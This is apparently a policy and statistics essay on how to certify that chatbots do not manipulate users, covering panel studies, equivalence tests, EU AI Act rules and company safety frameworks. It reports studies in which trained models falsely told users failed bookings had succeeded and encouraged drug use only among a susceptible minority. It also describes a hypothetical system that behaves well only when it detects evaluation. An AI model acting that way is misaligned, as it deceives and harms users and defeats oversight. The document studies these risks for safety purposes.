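$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_{\text{model, everyone}} + \left(\hat\tau_{\text{real, participants}} - \hat\tau_{\text{model, participants}}\right).$$

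Suppose a model predicts an effect of 10 points for 10,000 people whose characteristics are known. For 500 of them, chosen at random to take part in the experiment, it predicts 9.5 points and the real effect is 5, so the model overestimates by 4.5 points. Subtracting this error from 10 gives a combined estimate of 5.5 points. The correction removes the model's average error however bad the model is, and a good model makes the estimate more precise than one based on the 500 participants alone. The correction works only for the population the 500 were drawn from.

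### Optimising a system against the model

Errors that do little harm in a forecast can become serious when a developer uses a simulator to choose between systems. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a chatbot, each of which would move users by 12 points. The simulator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the developer releases the version with the smallest estimated effect. On average that estimate will be about 2.3 points, because the lowest of 1,000 random errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below zero. The developer has chosen the version whose effect the simulator most underestimates, and it will still move users by 12 points. Training a system to score well on the simulator can find such errors even more efficiently than picking from a list.

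Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that simulated people can be unrealistically easy to persuade by repetition. They compared five leading language models with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. The naive persuader ranked second of the six when an ordinary language model played the target, and first when that model was also given a description of how the target's beliefs fit together. In one case, a simulated person's belief started at 3 on a 100-point scale; GPT-5 barely moved it, while repetition raised it to 92. A model trained to persuade these targets might learn little more than to repeat its claim.

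The researchers then built a target that tracks its beliefs explicitly. A language model splits each message into separate claims, and the program adjusts a small network of beliefs according to each claim's relevance and its use of logic, emotion and authority. The naive persuader was the least persuasive against this target, partly by design, since a bare assertion contains little for the program to respond to. The team did not test how real people react to the naive persuader. Another language model rated the new target about as human-like as real participants (81 against 80 out of 100, compared with about 64 for the ordinary simulated people). But in a pilot test of how closely each simulator reproduced real participants' belief changes, the errors were almost identical, at 0.143 for the new target and 0.145 for the others. The choice of simulator therefore affects which AI looks most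 persuasive, and there is not yet much human data for deciding which simulator to trust.

Optimising against a learned model of human response can work when the model was trained on data from the same kind of people it is tested on. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues built a system that used a learned predictor to choose among draft replies, and it made a small language model more persuasive to real participants. The predictor had learned from conversations with the same kind of panel, and choosing the best of a dozen or so drafts exploits a predictor's errors much less than prolonged training does.

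### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to give an early demonstration of how a system might come to manipulate only some people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on conversations that simulated users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, the user wanted help with a booking and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

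In another setting, which resembled therapy, users described an urge, such as to take drugs or become violent, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. The model could distinguish the two groups by background information about each user, which typically suggested that a susceptible user was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the result did not depend on that particular clue.

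A minority this small can have such an influence because the model can treat the two groups differently. If it had to give everyone the same reply, encouraging drug use would please 2% of users and displease most of the others, so training would discourage it. Once the model can distinguish the groups, it can encourage drug use among the 2% without displeasing the other 98%.

The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in conventional safety data improved scores on those tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. The team also had a second language model filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users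 out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would rate each reply, so their experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Sharma and colleagues found that real users of Claude gave more favourable thumbs ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, which makes it more plausible that such users exist. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from the same period in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Neither finding shows that a released system has learned to single out a susceptible minority.

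Simulated users are more useful for testing what a system writes than for measuring how its words affect people. If a chatbot urges a simulated user to go back to drugs, the reply is unacceptable whether or not a real person would have followed the advice. How often such replies occur is less certain, because a system may behave differently with real people. Google DeepMind's model used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones. A test that finds no bad replies is weaker evidence still. The model trained by Williams and colleagues behaved badly only with users whose background contained a particular clue, so an evaluator who didn't think to include that clue would have found nothing wrong.

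## What it would take to certify that a system does not manipulate

A developer who says its chatbot does not manipulate people could mean several things. The table lists four, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What must carry over from the study to users |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no significant average effect in a panel | One panel experiment | Nothing, because the claim is only about the panel |
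| Its average effect on users is below a stated threshold | A panel experiment precise enough to rule out larger effects, plus data on users, or an experiment on users themselves | The average effect, through a selection diagram that yields a transport formula |
| Its effect is below the threshold in every identified group | The same for each group, including minors and people in crisis | Each group's effect, with overlap in every group |
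| It never manipulates any user in any conversation | A proof covering every possible user and conversation | A model of how every person responds, or a definition of manipulation that needs no such model |

The first claim has almost no bearing on users. The third covers only the groups someone has defined, so an evaluator who compared users by age and sex could pass a system that singles out gullible people of every age. The fourth covers more conversations than anyone can test, so only a proof could establish it.

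The first three claims also concern persuasion in general, so a chatbot could fail them by using accurate evidence to correct a false belief. Developers can measure manipulation more directly by giving the control group accurate, balanced information on the same question, and by measuring whether people believe false statements or make choices that leave them worse off. If a chat moves people further towards a falsehood than the balanced information does, something other than good evidence is probably responsible.

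### Showing that an effect is small

In a study with 50 people per condition and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the estimated effect is 4 points. If the chat raises the average rating by 3 points, the 95% interval runs from −4.8 to 10.8. The effect is not significant, but the data are compatible with an effect as large as that of many chatbots instructed to persuade. Small studies are the most likely to produce this result, so a rule that accepted it as evidence of safety would give developers a reason to recruit fewer people.

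An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a threshold $\Delta$, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the true effect is at least that large, in one direction or the other, and the data have to disprove it. With an estimated effect $d$ and standard error $SE$, the result passes at the usual 5% level in a large sample if

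$$\frac{\Delta - d}{SE} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\Delta + d}{SE} > 1.645.$$

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used such a test to show that an "AI-generated" label made little difference to how persuasive their chatbot was. They set the threshold in advance at 3.7 points in either direction. They estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, which implies a standard error of about 1.23. The estimate is therefore about 3.0 standard errors below the upper threshold and 3.1 above the lower one, so the result passes comfortably. The same data would have failed with a threshold of 2 points, because the interval extends to 2.08.

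A threshold of 3.7 points would be too generous for certifying a chatbot. In the American election experiment, the pro-Trump AI moved Harris supporters by a little over two points, which is below that threshold, yet few people would call a campaign tool with that effect harmless. Lower thresholds need much larger samples. The table gives the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero. Only effects in the direction the AI argues for count, so one of the two tests is enough.

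| What the developer wants to show | Participants, both conditions together |
|---|---|
| Average effect below 2 points | 2,500 |
| Average effect below 1 point | 9,900 |
| Effect below 2 points in each of 20 groups | 124,000 |

The figure in the last row is large because all 20 groups have to pass. If each had an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all 20 passed would be about 1%. For an 80% chance overall, each group needs a 98.9% chance, which takes about 6,200 people per group.

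A general assistant poses a further problem, because nobody has told it what to argue for. It might push some users to the left and others to the right, or agree with whatever each person already thinks. In either case, the average shift in opinion would be near zero. Researchers would have to define a direction for each person before the chat, such as away from the accurate answer or further towards the person's starting view.

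Enlarging the panel does not reduce transport error, the error from applying panel results to users. Suppose a panel puts the effect at 0.5 points, with an upper limit of 1.5. If an unmeasured trait, such as heavy reliance on chatbots in the earlier example, could add a bias of up to 4 points, the upper limit for users is 5.5. Recruiting a million panel members would lower this only to about 4.5, so a developer who needed an upper limit below 2 points would still fail.

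### What it means to find no harm

An average is the wrong measure for rare, serious harm, so a developer may prefer to report that none of the people in a study came to harm. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a study of n people finds no harmful cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000 after a study of 10,000 people with no harmful cases, which would mean 300,000 people among a billion users. If the study had only 30 vulnerable participants, the rate among such people could be nearly 10%.

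A developer might report both studies together and imply that the system would harm at most 3 in 10,000 vulnerable people. Supporting that limit would take 10,000 vulnerable participants, unless the developer assumes that vulnerable people respond much like everyone else, which is the point in doubt.

Both limits assume that the participants are a random sample of the population concerned. Thirty patients whom a clinic considers stable enough to take part are not a random sample of people in crisis. The calculation also assumes that the researchers notice every case. If they notice only half, each limit doubles. The limits also apply only to the length of the study, so a week without harm does not limit how much harm a year of use might cause.

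### Certifying conduct instead of effects

A developer can avoid some of these problems by making claims about what the system does rather than how it affects people. Akbulut and colleagues argue that evaluation should focus on the model's behaviour because researchers can observe it reliably before release. They measure it as the share of replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. These include the appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency used in their experiments, as well as pressure to conform and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

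An evaluator can test a system's conduct without harming anyone, by writing the messages a suicidal 15-year-old might send and judging the system's replies. The evaluator doesn't need to know how a real teenager would respond to them.

Conduct still has to carry over from tests to real use. If $r_c$ is the rate of manipulative replies in conversations of kind $c$, and $P^*(c)$ is the share of users' conversations of that kind, the rate among users is

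$$r^* = \sum_c r_c\,P^*(c).$$

Suppose 0.1% of replies about coding and 4% of replies about relationships are manipulative. If a test set is 90% coding and 10% relationships, the overall rate is about 0.5%. If users' conversations are 60% coding and 40% relationships, their rate is nearly 1.7%. Reweighting the test results to match users' conversations is easier than correcting persuasion effects measured on panels, because a developer can get the mix of conversations from its logs and the same system produces the replies in both settings.

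The formula fails if the system can distinguish a test from real use. In a selection diagram, a selection node then points at the reply itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The choice of test users also matters, because the DeepMind model used many more cues with simulated people than with real ones.

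A list of cues can also flag legitimate persuasion and miss manipulation. A doctor who warns a smoker about lung cancer is making a legitimate appeal to fear. An assistant that mentions only the true facts that favour one pension fund may manipulate its user without triggering any of the eight cues, and one that spends months winning someone's trust may never write an objectionable reply. Human and AI judges therefore need to see whole conversations and have some knowledge of the facts.

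Akbulut and colleagues do not think it is enough to examine a system's conduct, because whether manipulation succeeds also depends on the person. In their experiments, how often manipulative cues appeared was a poor guide to how well they worked. A developer therefore needs some experiments that measure effects on people, to find out which kinds of conduct do damage. But conduct is the better basis for a claim that has to cover people whom no study can include, because evidence about conduct does not depend on how those people respond.

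### Proofs that need a model of the human

Guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, aims to provide stronger assurance than testing does. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model.

Applied to manipulation, the world model has to include people. Let $b_t$ be a user's belief after message $t$, $m_t$ the system's next message and $v$ the user's characteristics. A model of the human is then a function

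$$b_{t+1} = f(b_t, m_t, v),$$

and the specification might be that, after any conversation the system could produce, the user's belief lies within 5 points of where balanced information would have left it. If $f$ implies that no message can add more than 0.5 points to this gap, and the system may send at most ten, the proof takes one line, because ten times 0.5 is 5.

The 0.5 has to be estimated from data, most likely from a panel. If a message can move a person in a manic episode by 4 points, the true gap could be 40 points. The proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false for that person. A selection diagram with no selection node pointing at the user's response expresses the same assumption. Readers may also trust a theorem more than an estimate, even when both rest on the same Prolific sample.

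The researchers could make the model more cautious by assuming that each message could move somebody by 20 points. The proof would then hold only for a system that can write almost nothing about the subject.

Proofs about what a system does don't require a model of the human. A developer might prove that a program that recommends products never receives anything the user has written about being lonely or in debt. That rules out one route to exploitation, whatever the user is like. But the program could still pick up clues from permitted data, such as messages sent at four in the morning, and the same restriction on a general assistant would prevent it from noticing that someone needs help. To rule out most of what people mean by manipulation, a verifier would also need a formal test of whether a text is misleading, which nobody has.

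The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among its examples of safety measures, according to the copy of the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if the techniques meet three conditions. They must aim to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect, they must do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide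 turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the provider need not have intended any manipulation. A system may have picked up the techniques from its training data or learned them by gaming human feedback. Harm need not have occurred either, as long as it is reasonably likely. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises and temporary discomfort would not normally count as significant.

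The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and partly subjective. The threshold doesn't match any of the four claims in the table. A system that often manipulates people without serious consequences would probably be lawful, while one with no average effect could break the law if it drove a few people to harm themselves.

Authorities should normally consider the effect on an "average" individual in the targeted group. This standard comes from consumer law, where courts judge how a typical person would react without requiring proof that a given percentage was misled. For highly personalised manipulation, or harm to specific vulnerable groups, authorities may examine particular individuals instead. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that encourages excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban would cover it if certain users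 could be expected to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and the provider had not taken adequate precautions.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines count temporary unemployment and heavy debt as possible examples of the last category but exclude loneliness, because anyone may experience it, though exploiting lonely people can still fall under the general ban on manipulation. Disability covers long-term mental impairments, so it is unclear whether a first, short psychotic episode would qualify. A developer that tested only the groups named in Article 5(1)(b) could therefore miss the isolated users who often appear in research on companion chatbots.

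The law also concerns outcomes that experiments cannot ethically produce. Anyone who cites persuasion experiments as evidence of compliance has to assume that a system which doesn't get people to waste a £1 bonus also won't do so with their savings.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the Act's rules for the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This definition fits election interference better than a chatbot that draws one teenager into a delusion, but signatories must also consider other risks, such as those to public mental health.

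Signatories to the Code promise that their evaluations will have external validity, which the Code defines as calibrating results so that they can serve as a "proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". This definition covers the model's behaviour but not whether people outside the study would respond as the participants did. A company may demonstrate external validity by documenting how the test differs from real use. Pearl and Bareinboim would probably object that this is another list of threats to validity that doesn't state which effects carry over despite them.

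Other parts of the Code are closer to what certification needs. Before release, a company must justify why the risks are acceptable, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company looks for qualified ones and finds none. If the model's involvement leads to a death, the company must report it within 10 days of learning of that involvement, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

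### Company frameworks and system cards

AI developers also publish their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google DeepMind (2026) still called it exploratory the following March. The April version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the risk as someone misusing a highly manipulative model in ways that could cause large-scale harm. That definition does not cover a companion chatbot that makes an isolated user dependent without anyone misusing it. The company leaves such cases to its other safety practices.

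Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the critical levels poses an acceptable risk. If a model does reach the level for manipulation, Google DeepMind can still release it after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The company considers, among other things, whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. It admits that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on this version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

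In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour.

The reports that accompany new models, often called system cards, apply these frameworks to particular systems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats manipulation as one of four main risk domains, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

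Google's results rest on the method of Akbulut and colleagues, whose experiments tested only text conversations and did not study vulnerable groups separately. The experiments are useful evidence about what people could do with the model, but they can't support a claim that it doesn't manipulate. A conclusion that a model is below a critical level depends on where the company set that level, and it concerns large-scale misuse rather than the released product's effect on ordinary users.

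### A conditional certificate

A more defensible certificate would state who and what it covers, what it assumes and when it expires. The table shows an example for an invented assistant.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults in Britain and the United States, with no claim about minors or people in acute crisis |
| Topics and duration | Health, money and politics, for up to three months of daily use |
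| Effect claim | Compared with the previous version, belief in false statements rises by less than 1 point on average |
| Conduct claim | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies on these topics manipulates the user, as judged from whole conversations |
| Transport assumptions | A published selection diagram, with trust and loneliness measured in both panel and users |
| Release | To randomly chosen users, in stages |
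| Checks after release | A randomised holdout and monitoring for serious harm |
| Withdrawal | Conditions fixed in advance |

The population stated in the certificate has to match the people who actually use the system. If the certificate doesn't cover 14-year-olds and the developer cannot keep them out, the developer needs separate evidence about how the system behaves with minors.

**Staged release.** By the zero-event bound, if none of $n$ randomly chosen users comes to harm, the rate of harm is at most about $3/n$, so the expected number of cases among the next $10n$ users is at most about 30. This holds at every stage if harm shows up before the next stage begins and the developer detects it. If the developer detects only a fifth of cases, the limit rises to 150. Doubling the number of users at each stage instead lowers the limit from 30 to six, but getting from 10,000 users to a billion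 then takes 17 expansions instead of five. With three months between stages, that is more than four years instead of 15 months.

Choosing the early users at random matters as much as their number. Volunteers for a trial version are likely to be enthusiasts, and the developer would then have to extrapolate from them to everyone else.

In a randomised holdout, the developer gives the new version to most users but keeps a random group on the old one. Both groups consist of real users with their own topics, moods and habits, so the developer no longer needs many of the assumptions required to apply a panel result to users. If responses have a standard deviation of 20 points, the developer needs answers from about 5,000 people per group to show that the new version's effect is less than 1 point larger than the old one's. If one user in 20 answers a survey, it has to invite 100,000 people per group.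 The total of 200,000 is 0.02% of a billion users.

The holdout compares only the old and new versions, so it will show no difference if both manipulate people equally. A group with no AI would give a better baseline, but its members could switch to a competitor. The users who answer surveys are a selected group, so part of the transport problem remains. Developers also need consent for such experiments, which the Zurich team did not obtain in its Reddit study.

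Holdouts can also help detect rare harms that surveys miss, if the developer counts signs of crisis in users' conversations. But a chatbot that discourages people from talking about suicide would lower that count without making anyone safer. So at least some outcome data has to come from outside the chat, such as health records that users agree to share.

**Monitoring and withdrawal.** The developer should decide before release which findings would end the certificate. These might include a confirmed death to which the system contributed, an upper limit above 1 point on the effect estimated from the holdout, or typical use lasting well beyond three months. A developer that ran a separate 5% test on fresh data every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Staff may learn to ignore such alarms, so the developer needs statistical methods designed for repeated checks.

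A change to the model should also end the certificate, or at least prompt a review of it. Under the Code, a company can skip some assessments for a model it considers "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, partly based on lightweight benchmarks. This is risky for persuasion, because two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by more than a third in how much they changed British participants' opinions.

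Most of these measures already appear in the Code. The Future of Life Institute copy lists staged access as a safety measure, end-user feedback and privacy-preserving log analysis as monitoring methods, and restriction or recall as responses to unacceptable risk. The main additions would be the transport assumptions and the holdout.

### Too weak or too costly

Critics could reasonably object that such a certificate covers the average adult, who is in little danger, and leaves out people at greater risk, such as a 14-year-old or someone in a manic episode. Companies could also narrow the certificate's conditions until any system passes, and the public would see the word "certified" and ignore the conditions.

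A regulator could address the labelling part of this objection by forbidding the unqualified phrase "does not manipulate". The part about vulnerable people is harder to answer. Requiring companies to prove the strongest claim would not help these people, because no evidence can establish it, and companies would either withdraw their systems or pretend to have proved it. For groups the certificate does not cover, strict rules on conduct and liability for harm probably offer more protection than any estimate of effects, and a certificate should not exempt a company from either.

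Even the conditional version would be too expensive for a start-up, though not for a company with a billion users. Testing 20 groups with 124,000 panel members, each paid for 20 minutes at £12 an hour, would cost about £500,000 in wages alone. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and the chapter allows simpler procedures for small ones. Certification could similarly require conduct tests for every system and holdouts only for those with millions of users, which are also the only ones with enough users to run them.

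Delay is the more serious drawback. The model being tested could be replaced before a 15-month release finishes, and the release would keep a better system from people who might benefit, including users of an older version that handles crises badly. Holdouts are easier to defend because they can run while most people have the new version. A slow, staged release makes most sense for changes that could alter the system's influence on its users, such as long-term memory or training on their feedback.
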